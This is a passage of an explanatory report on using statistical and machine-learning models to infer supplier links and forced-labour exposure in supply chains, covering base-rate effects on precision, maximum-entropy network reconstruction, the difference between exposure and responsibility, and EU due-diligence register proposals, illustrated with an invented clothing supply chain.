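Most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen linked pair a higher score than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, which is the share of unlinked pairs that the model wrongly flags, as the cut-off changes.

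An early test used the car industry. Brintrup, Wichmann and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Hidden Links in Supply Networks*, took the supplier networks of Jaguar Land Rover, Saab and Volvo from MarkLines, the car-industry database. They gave the classifier four features:

- how well the seller's products match what makers of the buyer's products tend to buy
- how often the same customers buy from both firms
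- how many products the two firms have in common
- how many known partners each firm has

The AUROC was about 0.8 for all three networks. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the number of known partners as an input, which suggests that a firm with few recorded links will tend to get low scores whatever it sells.

Graph neural networks then raised the score. *Data Considerations in Graph Representation Learning for Supply Chain Networks* (Aziz, Kosasih and colleagues, 2021) combined 41,826 car-industry companies with their products, locations and certificates in one graph, and reached an AUROC of 0.877 for predicting who buys from whom. The paper compared this with 0.76 for the earlier method, but Brintrup and colleagues reported 0.76 as that method's accuracy and 0.81 as its AUROC, so the improvement was smaller than it looked. The same model did worse than chance, at 0.43, when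 predicting which certificates a company holds. The graph neural network in Kosasih and Brintrup's *A machine learning approach for predicting hidden links in supply chain* (2022) scored about 0.95 on car-industry data, according to the review.

Such scores are hard to interpret partly because the unlinked pairs in a test can be too easy to reject. Aziz and colleagues made theirs by altering true facts, for instance by swapping one of the two firms for another. A random swap may pair a tyre maker with a firm that has no use for tyres, and a model gets credit for rejecting that pair. Aziz and colleagues expected their method to help businesses "sever links with nefarious entities", which would require it to distinguish between two tyre makers that could both plausibly supply the same customer.

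Most countries have no list of known links to train on. Mungo, Lafond and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing production networks using machine learning*, therefore used only features that are available almost everywhere, mainly a firm's industry, location and size. They applied gradient boosting to two commercial databases, Compustat and FactSet, and to part of Ecuador's tax data. When they trained and tested a model on the same dataset, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.95, about as good as the car-industry models that relied on known links. The samples were modest, with 915 firms for Compustat, 6,714 for FactSet and 10,000 for Ecuador, according to Bhattathiripad and Veetil.

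The harder test was whether a model would work for places outside its training data. When a model was trained on FactSet's American and Chinese firms and tested on its Japanese firms, the AUROC stayed above 0.75. When a model was trained on FactSet and tested on Ecuador's tax data, or the reverse, the AUROC dropped much further but was still better than chance.

FactSet covers mostly large firms in rich countries, while the tax data cover firms of every size in a developing one. The datasets also differ in which links they include, because FactSet mostly records a firm's largest customers. To make Ecuador's network look like FactSet's, Bacilieri and Astudillo-Estevez had to remove firms and then delete links, choosing small links more often (*Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information*, 2023). A model trained on FactSet probably learns which relationships get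 into FactSet as much as who trades with whom.

Clothing buyers most need inferred links for small mills in countries whose tax records they cannot see, where a tool has to use a model trained on data from elsewhere. In their review, Mungo and colleagues suggest training on tax records from several countries, since complete national networks closely resemble one another. Comparing methods is also hard because researchers have no shared test data. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes supply chains as an early field that has few benchmarks because no single party sees the whole network.

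### Why a good score can produce bad flags

An economy of one million firms with 40 suppliers each, about the average in complete tax data, would have 40 million links. Since any firm could in principle supply any other, it would have about a trillion ordered pairs, so only one in 25,000 would be a real link. Suppose a model finds 85% of the real links and wrongly flags 15% of the unlinked pairs. The table shows its precision on a balanced test and across the whole economy. The last row assumes a model with the same recall but a much lower false-positive rate.

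| Pairs screened | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 links and 1,000 non-links | 15% | 850 | 150 | 85% |
| All pairs in the economy | 15% | 34 million | 150 billion | 0.02% |
| All pairs in the economy | 0.1% | 34 million | 1 billion | 3% |

The model is identical in the first two rows. Only the base rate has changed, from one pair in two to one in 25,000. The general formula is

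precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

For half of its flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than 34 of every million unlinked pairs. Links can be even rarer in real economies, which would lower that limit. The American network that Bhattathiripad and Veetil generated has 6.46 million firms and 340 million links, so about one pair in 120,000 is linked.

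The AUROC does not reflect this because it compares one linked pair with one unlinked pair, however rare links are. It therefore hardly changes when researchers discard more or fewer unlinked pairs, which is why Mungo and colleagues recommend it for comparing studies. They advise anyone who reports precision-based scores to also state the proportion of linked to unlinked pairs.

Brintrup and colleagues tested their models on heavily imbalanced data and published the counts, so their results show the effect in a real network. For Jaguar Land Rover, logistic regression flagged 501 of the 749 links in the test, but also 45,878 pairs with no recorded link. Its AUROC was 0.81 and its precision was 1.1%. That precision was still several times better than picking pairs at random would give, since only about one pair in 430 had a link.

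Some of those 45,878 pairs may be real links that are missing from the database. If the database held only a tenth of the real links, and the model found the missing ones at the same rate as the recorded ones, the share of its flags that were correct would rise sharply, but only to about 11%.

A higher cut-off helps more. Among the model's most confident predictions for Volvo, about 300 links were right and about 300 were wrong, a precision of 50%. Recall was 19%. Results for the other two networks were worse. A purchasing manager could make good use of such a list when deciding which suppliers to question, but any one firm on it has only about an even chance of being correctly linked.

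### What language models add

Language models are trained on a lot of text about companies and industries, so they might be able to judge whether one company plausibly supplies another. Extracting links from web pages, by contrast, relies on text that states the relationship. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (*InterCorpRel-LLM*, 2025) took 3,211 listed American companies and their 11,635 links from FactSet. They gave several models a description of each company and its known partners, then asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether one company supplied the other. The main test had 1,954 linked pairs and 1,954 unlinked pairs chosen at random.

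Without special training for the task, GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, reached an F1 score of only 0.23. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o also missed most of the real links. The researchers' own system scored 0.85. It connects a small language model, Vicuna-7B, to a graph neural network, and the researchers trained only the layer between the two.

The large gap between GPT-5 and the trained system depends heavily on the test. The published F1 scores and accuracy figures imply that GPT-5 found about one in eight real links and rarely flagged an unlinked pair. The trained system found about 97% of the links and wrongly flagged about 30% of the unlinked pairs. When half of all pairs are links, a model that always answered yes would have an F1 score of 0.67, almost three times GPT-5's. Across all pairs of the 3,211 companies, where about one in 900 is a recorded link, the trained system's precision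 would be about 0.4%.

GPT-5's rare positive answers may well have been the more trustworthy, but the test is too small to show whether they were. It had fewer than 2,000 unlinked pairs, so it cannot distinguish a model that wrongly flags one pair in 2,000 from one that wrongly flags one in 100,000. In the imaginary economy, the first model would produce 500 million false links and the second 10 million.

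Sun and colleagues also tested pairs in which neither company had appeared in the training data, as would often happen with obscure suppliers. Their own system kept its score of 0.85, while the F1 score of one ordinary graph neural network fell from 0.54 to 0.19 and another's fell to zero. The test included only 95 linked pairs, and the comparison is flawed. The network with an F1 score of zero has a reported accuracy of 0.73, but a model that finds no links can't be right more than half the time if half the pairs are linked. The graph networks' figures therefore probably come from a different mix of pairs.

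### Narrowing the search

A tool can start from what Velmar needs, which is cotton yarn, instead of considering a trillion pairs. Suppose 300 spinning mills could realistically supply the yarn and Velmar buys from six of them. The base rate is then 2% rather than one in 25,000. With the same recall of 0.85 and false-positive rate of 15%, the model would flag about five real suppliers and 44 other mills, for a precision of about 10%. That is several hundred times higher than the precision from screening the whole economy.

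The gain would probably be smaller in practice. A model tested on random pairs gets much of its score from rejecting implausible ones, such as an iron mine supplying a weaver, and the shortlist has already removed those. If the false-positive rate among spinning mills were 30%, precision would fall to about 5%. A shortlist can also exclude the actual supplier, for example if Velmar buys imported yarn through a trader. Detailed product data would help with both problems, and the review found that knowing what firms make substantially improves predictions.

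The same arithmetic affects the probability that a tool displays. A model that learned from equal numbers of links and non-links will tend to give scores as if half of all pairs traded, unless its developer corrects them. Suppose Tarsin's score of 0.6 came from a model trained on spinning and weaving mills in this way, while in reality only 2% of such pairs trade. To correct the score, the developer converts it to odds and multiplies by the real odds of a link:

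(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.031.

This corresponds to a probability of about 3%. The chance that every link in the path from Kestrel Bay to the mill in the news story is real would then be about 0.02, compared with 0.40 in the original example. An analyst can't tell from the screen whether a 0.6 is a corrected probability or a raw score, so the vendor has to say which it is and how it checked.

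### Drawing a whole network from totals

When there is no data on which firms supply which, researchers can start from totals that governments publish. An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from every other, for example how much all weavers pay all spinners. Combining the table with each firm's total sales and purchases narrows the range of possible supplier networks, but a vast number still fit the data.

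Maximum-entropy methods do not pick one of these. They assign a probability to every possible network, chosen to match the known totals while assuming as little else as possible. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so the method looks for the most even spread that fits the data. In a common version, the probability that firm i supplies firm j is

pᵢⱼ = z sᵢ bⱼ / (1 + z sᵢ bⱼ),

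where sᵢ is the seller's total sales to other firms, bⱼ is the buyer's total purchases from them, and z is a constant that sets the overall number of links. If z sᵢ bⱼ is 0.2, the probability is about 0.17. If the seller were twice as large, it would be about 0.29.

This version does not use information about products, so it would give a large forestry company a high probability of supplying a large car maker, an example from Devetak and Mandel (2026), in *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction*. To address this, they multiply z sᵢ bⱼ by the recorded flow of money between the two firms' industries. Spinners then connect mostly to weavers. But two spinning mills with equal sales still get the same probability of supplying Velmar, because nothing in the formula distinguishes them.

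To get the probability of a complete network, these models usually treat every link as independent of the others and multiply:

P(G) = ∏ pᵢⱼ (over pairs with a link) × ∏ (1 − pᵢⱼ) (over pairs without one).

If two possible links are independent and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the chance that the first exists and the second does not is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Assuming independence makes the calculation manageable for millions of firms, but firms don't choose each supplier independently. Suppose Velmar gets all its yarn from one of two mills, and each is equally likely. Treating these as two independent links of probability 0.5 would give a 25% chance that it buys from both and a 25% chance that it buys from neither.

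Devetak and Mandel tested the method on Hungarian tax data for 2021, which covered about 200,000 firms. They hid the real links, generated ten networks with each version of the method, and compared them with the real network. With the better of two ways of setting transaction values, the version without industry flows misplaced trade between industries by an amount equal to 91% of all trade. Adding the flows cut the error to 4.1%. But this version was given those flows as a target, so the lower error does not show that it linked the right firms.

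In a tougher test, the networks were used to identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage to the Hungarian economy. They identified just over a third of the top 100 and almost never any of the top ten. Including the industry flows made little difference.

A similar test on Ecuador gave better results. Fessina, Cimini and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk*, compared four models on tax data from 2008, keeping 29,089 firms and 130,044 larger transactions. The best two found seven of the ten riskiest firms and nine of the top 15. Devetak and Mandel attribute part of the difference to their own use of a public input-output table, which follows different accounting rules from firms' records. Fessina and colleagues calculated their industry totals from the real network, an advantage unavailable in countries without firm-level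 data.

The best model for Ecuador missed six of the 15 riskiest firms. These six were among the smallest of the 15, and the model listed six much bigger firms instead. Methods of this kind assign more and larger links to bigger firms, so labour monitors who use them can easily overlook a small supplier in a crucial position. Fessina and colleagues also warn that tax data have gaps, so a test will count a correct prediction as an error if the real link was never declared.

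Bhattathiripad and Veetil's networks are the largest of this type, and they show the widest gap between how well they reproduce totals and how well they represent individual firms. When the researchers added up the links in their American network by industry, only about 6% of the trade was misallocated. In their Japanese network, the spread in the number of customers per firm was close to that in the observed network. But the firms in the American network are artificial. The researchers created one for each firm in the official counts and drew its size at random from the published size band. A user could study how a disruption spreads through such a network but could not look up a particular mill. Because the links are drawn independently, fewer than one in 1,000 runs in both directions, compared with about three in 100 in a sample of real American firms.

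### What a network that is right on average can support

A close match between two firms' sales is weak evidence that they trade, because the sales of many unconnected firms also move together. In *Revealing production networks from firm growth dynamics*, Mungo and Moran (2023) found that the sales of firms that trade with each other rise and fall together more than those of random pairs. But when they used this pattern to predict links, the F1 score was only 0.2 to 0.3, as the review reports, and the method did not consistently beat simple benchmarks.

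These errors matter less when an answer draws on many links, because some of the errors cancel out. A reconstructed network can help estimate how a flood in a cotton region would affect weavers, or what share of European clothing firms have a suspected violator within three steps. It could also support the EU directive's scoping exercise, which does not require a company to name any firm. But each use needs its own test, because the Hungarian networks reproduced trade between industries almost perfectly and still failed to identify the most important firms.

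Averaging over many links does not make an accusation against one firm more reliable. If 20 similar mills could have supplied Velmar and two did, a model may be right to give each a probability of 0.1. A company that treated all 20 as suppliers would wrongly link 18 of them to Velmar. Some methods hide this uncertainty by producing a single network, which Mungo and colleagues describe as very unlikely to be the true one even when it fits the data best. On a map, its inferred links can look the same as links taken from a customs record.

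Evidence about a specific pair of firms is much stronger. The review describes a study that combined phone records from a European country with a survey of firms' main suppliers and customers. If two firms averaged more than 30 seconds a day on the phone with each other, the chance that they did business was about 90%. The researchers still did not know which firm was the seller, so they chose the direction at random, weighted by how much the firms' industries sold to each other. Retailers don't have such phone records, but they can ask for an invoice to confirm that two firms trade.

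Kestrel Bay can reasonably use the inferred link to decide what to ask Orrin about first. Naming Tarsin as a supplier, or telling Orrin to avoid its yarn, would be unfair to the mill because it would have difficulty disproving the link. If a recorded link were false, Tarsin could point to the mistake in the document. The inferred link is based on Tarsin's sector, size and location, and the tool may have all of these right even if the link is false.

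## Being connected to a violator and being involved in the violation

Suppose further checks confirm every link in the shirt example. Velmar Textiles buys yarn from Tarsin Spinning, and Tarsin is the mill that withheld its workers' passports. Kestrel Bay is then certainly exposed, because a path in the supply network leads from the retailer to a violator. But that does not show that Tarsin's yarn is in the shirts, or that Kestrel Bay did anything wrong.

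### What exposure leaves open

People easily confuse exposure with four stronger claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Kestrel Bay is exposed to Tarsin | Records of the links from Tarsin to Velmar, Velmar to Orrin and Orrin to Kestrel Bay |
| Kestrel Bay buys the affected product | An invoice showing that its shirts use a type of cloth that Velmar weaves from Tarsin's yarn |
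| The shirts contain the affected input | Batch records that follow the yarn into the cloth and the cloth into the shirts |
| Kestrel Bay contributes to the harm | Evidence that its own conduct, such as its prices or deadlines, helped to bring the abuse about |
| Kestrel Bay is legally liable | A law that applies to the company, a breach of it and, in most claims for damages, harm that the breach caused |

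The claims do not build on one another in a fixed order, since a company can contribute to harm at a supplier that no tool has flagged. Under Principle 13 of the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, from the UN's human-rights office (OHCHR), a company can cause harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through its operations, products or services and a business relationship.

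Kestrel Bay would cause harm if it kept its own warehouse workers' passports. It would contribute to harm if it doubled an order a week before the deadline and refused to move the date, and Orrin then made its sewing workers work through the night. If the shirts contain Tarsin's yarn but Kestrel Bay had no part in how the mill treats its workers, the retailer is directly linked to the abuse. The link can be direct even when the supplier is beyond tier 1, because the Principles count firms throughout the value chain as business relationships.

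The company's responsibility depends on which of these applies. A company that causes harm should stop it and provide a remedy. One that contributes should end its contribution, use its influence over the other firm and help with the remedy. One that is only linked to the harm should use its influence to prevent or reduce it, but the Principles do not require it to provide the remedy itself.

It is often hard to distinguish contributing to a harm from being linked to it. The 2011 commentary to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, published by OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, requires a contribution to be substantial, meaning an activity that causes, facilitates or incentivises another party to do the harm. A group of banks proposed to judge a bank's involvement by its "proximity" to the harm, which they derived from the type of financial product. Ruggie (2017), who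 wrote the Guiding Principles, objected that this test had no basis in them. For the same reason, he rejected a test of whether the company benefits. A monitoring tool that scores a company by its number of steps from a violator has a similar problem, because distance may affect how much influence the company has but does not show what the company did.

The terms "cause", "contribute" and "directly linked" do not determine legal liability. *Practical definitions of cause, contribute, and directly linked*, a 2017 discussion draft from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, notes that the UN and OECD standards are not designed to define it. A court would apply national law to the facts, and a supply map contains few of the facts it would need.

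### A supplier with two factories

Suppose Velmar has two factories that weave the same white shirting. The eastern factory uses Tarsin's yarn, and the western one uses yarn from a mill with a clean record. All of Orrin's cloth comes from the western factory.

In a network whose nodes are firms, Velmar is one node, so the path from Kestrel Bay to Tarsin exists whichever factory wove the cloth. An invoice for "white shirting, Velmar Textiles" does not show which factory it was, since both make white shirting. Kestrel Bay buys the affected type of product, but its shirts contain none of the affected yarn, and only a dispatch note or batch number would show this. If the eastern factory wove only denim, the product name would clear the shirts. If Velmar stored both mills' yarn together and kept no batch records, it might be impossible to tell which shirts contained Tarsin's.

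On these facts Kestrel Bay is probably not directly linked to the withheld passports, because none of its products involve Tarsin. It still has a reason to raise the matter with Velmar, whose managers could switch the western factory to Tarsin's yarn next month.

Solar-panel makers are a real case of the same problem. *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy, 2023) assessed ten of them for inputs from China's Uyghur Region, where the government runs forced-labour programmes. In 2022 the region produced about 35% of the world's polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels. Some of the largest manufacturers had set up separate supply chains, mostly for the American market, that they said used nothing from the region. These chains made up roughly 7–14% of capacity at the companies based in China. For their other products, the companies still bought from suppliers with ties to the region.

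Crawford and Murphy therefore rated product lines separately where they could. They also used "exposure" more narrowly, to mean a heightened risk that a supply chain includes an input from the region. Of their 16 ratings, seven were "very high", their label for lines verified to use such inputs, four were "high" and five were "none (unverified)". No line received "none (verified)", which required a company to disclose its full supply chain. They revised their assessment of Maxeon, one of the manufacturers, when it sent further evidence.

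A separate product line may satisfy a customs officer who needs to know whether a panel contains a banned input, but it does much less for the workers if the manufacturer sells its other panels in countries without a ban.

Most supply databases lack the detail for such distinctions because they show what a firm makes but not what it sold to a particular customer. In Rolf and colleagues' car-industry network, 92% of firms have at least one listed product, but few of the links between firms do. Guesses about the missing products can greatly change the results. Rolf and colleagues simulated what happens when a major supplier fails and its customers look for replacements. The damage was four to five times as large when a replacement had to make a similar product as when it only had to share some product with the failed supplier. With other ways of filling in the missing products and judging similarity,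 the factor ranged from 1.2 to 18.

### A model in which almost every company is exposed

Hurt, Ledebur and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Due Diligence Risk Assessment for the EU*, estimated how common exposure is across the EU. They created an artificial network of firms that matched official counts by country, sector and size, and gave each firm a number of suppliers and customers typical of its size. They then linked firms at random, favouring pairs of sectors that trade more with each other. The network had about 30.8 million firms and 894 million links, or 29 links per firm. To represent imports, they used placeholder firms outside the EU, each with one customer, and assigned these to countries using UN trade data.

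Hurt and colleagues used the US Department of Labor's list of goods made with child or forced labour and a database of human-rights lawsuits to decide which foreign firms were potential violators. Neither source could be used to identify individual firms in an artificial network, so the researchers counted every firm in a listed country and sector as a potential violator.

Their risk indicator uses a table A with a row and a column for every firm. The entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if firm j supplies firm i, and 0 otherwise. A list v has a 1 for each potential violator and a 0 for every other firm. The indicator for firm i at tier k is

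Riskₖ(i) = 1 if (Aᵏv)ᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying v by A counts each firm's suspect direct suppliers. Multiplying by A again counts the two-step routes from each firm to a suspect, and each further multiplication adds a step. In the shirt's supply chain, with Tarsin as the only suspect, Av has a 1 for Velmar, A²v has a 1 for Orrin and A³v has a 1 for Kestrel Bay, so Kestrel Bay is exposed at tier 3. The table contains no amounts or products, so a supplier of one box of buttons counts as much as the main cloth supplier.

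When the list of goods made by child or forced labour was used to identify potential violators, 8.5% of EU firms had one at tier 1, 82.4% at tier 2 and 99.1% at tier 3. Large firms were more exposed because they have more suppliers. Among firms with over 250 employees, the share with a potential violator at tier 1 was mostly between 30% and 50% using the list, and between 40% and 90% using the lawsuits.

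These percentages depend heavily on treating whole sectors as suspect. The lawsuit database included a class action by women who accused Walmart of sex discrimination, so the model counted the whole American wholesale and retail sector as potential violators. In that version of the model, this sector and American carmaking were the largest sources of exposure for Germany's car industry. The 99.1% is therefore the share of firms with a path to a listed country and sector, not the share with forced labour in their supply chains.

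Hurt and colleagues counted whole sectors because they had no reliable estimates of how many firms in each commit abuses. They expect that most companies would be connected to a real violator even if there were few violators. They also say that no conclusions can be drawn about an individual business, because the firms and links are artificial.

Other simplifications leave out real connections. The foreign placeholder firms have no suppliers of their own, so every path ends at the first firm outside the EU. If Kestrel Bay were an EU company, the model would include a supplier like Orrin but no firms further up the chain, so it would miss both Velmar and Tarsin. The model also leaves out agriculture, although forced labour in cotton fields is one of the main concerns about clothing.

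### Why a few steps reach almost everyone

Simple arithmetic gives a similar pattern. If every firm has 40 suppliers and no two firms share a supplier, as in the earlier example, and 0.1% of firms are violators scattered at random, the chance that a group of n suppliers includes at least one violator is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Tier | Number of suppliers | Chance of at least one violator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4% |
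| 2 | 1,600 | 80% |
| 3 | 64,000 | nearly 100% |

Overlap between suppliers lowers these figures, but by tier 3 the effect is small. If only 800 of the 1,600 suppliers at tier 2 were distinct firms, the chance at that tier would fall to 55%. At tier 3, it would still be over 99% even if only 5,000 of the 64,000 suppliers were distinct.

When most nodes in a network have many links, a few steps connect almost any two of them. Network researchers call this the small-world effect. Hubs shorten the paths further because a single firm can connect thousands of customers to thousands of suppliers.

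Hurt and colleagues trace a real example in the car industry, using evidence of forced labour from a database by the campaign group Jewish World Watch. Xinjiang Nonferrous Metal Industry Group, a state-owned mining company, supplies the aluminium producer Xinjiang Zhonghe through a subsidiary. Zhonghe supplies Minth Group, which makes car-body parts and trim and sells to almost every large carmaker. This puts those carmakers within three steps of the mining company. But Minth has more than 50 plants and serves customers in 30 countries, so the two-factory problem applies here too. The path does not show which cars, if any, contain metal from Xinjiang.

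A tool that flagged every company with a violator in its first three tiers would flag careful and careless companies alike. It is more useful to know where the violators are and how many there are, so Hurt and colleagues also counted the links between each EU sector and the listed foreign sectors. When they used the child- and forced-labour list, most of the German car industry's suspect links were to Chinese suppliers of metal products, textiles and leather, machinery, computers and chemicals. Rubber and plastics from Vietnam and Malaysia also stood out. A carmaker could use these results to decide where to look first, which is the purpose of the scoping exercise in the EU directive.

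### The case for assessing each supplier once

Hurt and colleagues concluded that EU law should focus on suppliers, with public authorities keeping registers of compliant and non-compliant firms. They were judging the Commission's 2022 draft, which covered companies with more than 500 employees and over €150 million in turnover, and not the narrower directive now in force. Several of the researchers have since developed the proposal. Their argument has five premises:

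1. Supply chains overlap. After a few tiers most companies depend on the same firms, so if every company checks its whole chain, many will check the same supplier.
2. Exempting small purchases would not solve this. A random network stays connected until the average firm has only about one monitored supplier and one monitored customer. With about 30 of each, a rule would have to exempt the vast majority of links, including many that lead to violators.
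3. There are far fewer firms than links. Checking 30 million firms instead of 900 million links would reduce the number of assessments by a factor of 30.
4. Firms last longer than links. Felbermayr, Friesenbichler and colleagues (2025), in *EU Supply Chain Regulations between Efficiency and Effectiveness*, cite Hungarian tax data in which about 60% of supply links lasted no more than a year, while only 20–30% of firms entered or left the network.
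5. A shared verdict gives suppliers a stronger reason to comply. A supplier that fails one retailer's check loses one customer, but a supplier on an EU blacklist would lose all its EU customers.

Felbermayr, Friesenbichler and Klimek (2023), in *Proposals for an Efficient and Effective Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence in Europe*, add that well-run suppliers can suffer under the present system, because a buyer that cannot tell good firms from bad ones may leave a risky country altogether. A certificate would help good suppliers stand out, and they would have to pass only one assessment instead of one for each customer.

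*Designing EU Supply Chain Regulation* (Felbermayr, Friesenbichler and colleagues, 2024) proposes that public authorities keep a list of barred suppliers. Trade unions, NGOs and individuals could send the authorities evidence. Private certifiers under public supervision would approve compliant suppliers for a limited period. EU companies could buy from approved suppliers without checking them and would have to carry out due diligence only on suppliers that were neither barred nor approved. The certifiers, which the paper compares to financial auditors, would be liable for the checks instead of the importers.

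The premise about overlap is convincing, but the thirtyfold saving applies only if companies would otherwise have to check every link within three tiers. Hurt and colleagues estimated that the draft directive covered about 20,000 EU companies, which had 9 million links to 5 million direct suppliers. Assessing each supplier once would therefore save less than half the work at tier 1. The present directive lets companies focus on the areas where harm is most likely, which removes much of the duplication the register was meant to avoid. The thirtyfold estimate also assumes that all assessments cost the same, although a certifier that accepted liability for a mill would probably examine it more thoroughly than a retailer scanning a database.

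The evidence on how long links last is less clear than the 2025 paper implies. In 2023, Hurt and colleagues reported that about half of links lasted more than a year and described this as a remarkable degree of stability. In 2025, some of the same researchers used a similar figure to show that supply chains are highly dynamic. Firms last longer than links on either reading, so an assessment of a firm should stay useful for longer than an assessment of a link.

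The 2025 paper also criticises the Commission's proposed amendments for concentrating on direct suppliers (tier 1), but the final text contains no general limit to them. A single EU country probably could not replace company checks with the register. According to a legal opinion published by Oxfam, the directive's rules on risk analysis, prevention and remedy are fully harmonised, so national law may not depart from them.

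### What a shared register could get wrong

Separate checks waste effort, but they can also catch mistakes. Friesenbichler, Klimek and Meyer argue in *The dual challenge of cost-efficiency and effectiveness in EU supply chain regulation* that assessing each firm once would give complete coverage with no redundancy. But if one assessor misses a real violation 30% of the time, three independent assessors would all miss it less than 3% of the time. A single certifier would still miss it 30% of the time, and the supplier's EU customers would have no duty to check again.

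A wrong entry on the blacklist would reach every buyer too. Suppose the authority confuses Velmar Textiles with Velmar Textile Mills, the unrelated firm with a court judgment against it for child labour. Velmar Textiles would lose all its EU customers at once, including any that knew the firm well enough to spot the mistake. This can already happen informally if many retailers subscribe to the same database, and the supplier may then never learn why its orders stopped. A public register could at least give the supplier a way to object. IfW Kiel's *Economic Evaluation of a Due Diligence Law*, an earlier study that favoured a blacklist, said that firms must be able to see the file, correct errors and present their case before the authority lists them.

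The register would also need to specify whether its entries cover firms or individual factories. Listing Velmar as a firm would bar the western factory along with the eastern one. Listing each factory separately would be fairer, but it would require more assessments, and an inspector would have to check that Velmar was not moving yarn between the two.

Some abuse results from the relationship between buyer and supplier. The supplier Orrin might pass an inspection in March, then force its staff to work nights in November because the retailer Kestrel Bay doubled an order. An assessment of Orrin alone could miss Kestrel Bay's part in this. In its analysis of the directive, Initiative Lieferkettengesetz (2024), a German coalition that campaigns for supply-chain laws, regards fair purchasing practices as a proven way to prevent or repair exploitative conditions. The analysis is not a reply to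 the register proposal, but a list of suppliers would leave out purchasing practices. If certification also freed Kestrel Bay from liability, the retailer would have less reason to change its ordering.

OHCHR urged the EU to set different expectations for companies that cause, contribute to or are linked to harm, and warned against relying too much on contracts and audits. A register could meet this concern if it replaced only the inspection of suppliers and left companies responsible for their own conduct. Verfassungsblog's *Bureaucracy rhetoric* defends company-level due diligence on related grounds, because it lets a company judge a risk in context. A regular customer may be better able than an authority with a list of 5 million firms to tell whether a late wage payment is a single mistake or part of a pattern.

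Influence over a supplier also depends on a relationship with it. As long as Velmar buys Tarsin's yarn, it can make its next order conditional on the return of the passports, and Orrin and Kestrel Bay can press it to do so. A blacklist would end that leverage once it took effect, and the workers could lose their jobs without getting their passports back. Felbermayr et al. accept that the directive is meant to make companies "stay and improve" rather than "cut and run", but argue that the threat of losing every EU customer would make suppliers comply before they were blacklisted. That threat is weaker for a mill that can sell outside the EU.

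Company-level checks do not always preserve these relationships either. Von Heyden cites initial evidence from the clothing industry that companies tend to drop risky suppliers under Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act. Felbermayr and colleagues point to preliminary evidence that French importers withdrew from small, risky countries after France passed a similar law. The 2024 version of their proposal would make blacklisting temporary, letting suppliers return once they complied. Giving suppliers time to fix violations before a ban took effect would go further, because Tarsin's customers could still demand the passports during that time.

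## Evidence of labour abuse and environmental harm at a site

Even a complete record of who sells to whom would not show whether Tarsin Spinning withholds its workers' passports. Examining the yarn would not help either, because yarn spun by coerced workers looks like any other. Laukyte and Arismendy Mengual (2024), in *AI in supply chains*, also note that exporters and wholesalers mix goods made by forced labour with the rest. The evidence has to come from the mill, from people who worked there, or from signs outside the mill that tend to accompany abuse.

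### Direct evidence, indirect indicators and general risk

Direct evidence shows the abuse itself at an identified site. An indirect indicator is a fact that often accompanies abuse but may have an innocent explanation. Country or sector risk is an estimate of how common abuse is across a group of firms. The table ranks these three by what they can establish, using invented evidence about Tarsin.

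| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | Several workers describe how a manager took their passports | Abuse took place at this mill | Whether it continues, and how many people it affects |
| Indirect indicator | An advertisement for jobs at the mill resembles others that led to forced labour | The mill deserves a closer look | Whether anyone was abused |
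| Country or sector risk | Inspectors have often found forced labour in the region's spinning mills | Mills of this kind deserve attention first | Everything about this particular mill |

The ranking assumes that the evidence is sound. Testimony about the wrong mill is worth less than a well-documented regional pattern.

Research on fishing shows how coarse measures of general risk can be. *Modern slavery and the race to fish* used a national slavery index, which covers only whole countries, as a stand-in for conditions at sea because reliable figures for fisheries did not exist. *Revealing global risks of labor abuse and illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* provides finer maps by combining experts' ratings with records of more than 8.7 million fishing trips. A seafood buyer could use either source to decide which fleets to examine first, but neither is evidence against a particular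 ship. Tools that add country and sector points to every supplier's score mix general risk with evidence about the supplier, so an honest mill in a high-risk country can end up with a worse score than an abusive mill elsewhere.

### The eleven indicators of forced labour

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, defines forced labour as work that a person is made to do under threat of a penalty and has not offered to do voluntarily. Threats and consent are hard to observe, so the ILO also lists eleven indicators for inspectors, police and NGO staff to look for. *RaFoLa* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2022) gives an example of each, such as a migrant whose driver grabbed her passport at immigration. The right-hand column below is a rough guide to what someone outside the workplace might find.

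| Indicator | Possible outside trace |
|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | A workforce of migrants who do not speak the local language |
| Deception | An advertisement or contract that differs from the actual job |
| Restriction of movement | Guards, fences, barred windows |
| Isolation | A remote site or a very long voyage |
| Physical and sexual violence | Usually none, apart from medical or police records |
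| Intimidation and threats | Usually none |
| Retention of identity documents | Usually none |
| Withholding of wages | Payroll and bank records, which an employer may falsify |
| Debt bondage | Loan papers or receipts for recruitment fees |
| Abusive working and living conditions | Run-down dormitories, unsafe buildings |
| Excessive overtime | Shift records, lights at night, hours spent fishing |

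The traces that are easiest to see are often weak evidence of abuse, since many lawful employers hire migrants or run remote sites. Confiscated passports are strong evidence, but satellites cannot detect them. An indicator does not prove forced labour, either. McDonald, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor*, caution that some crew members may choose to work in poor conditions. Those conditions may still be unlawful and call for action, but the right remedy differs from that for forced labour.

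### News reports

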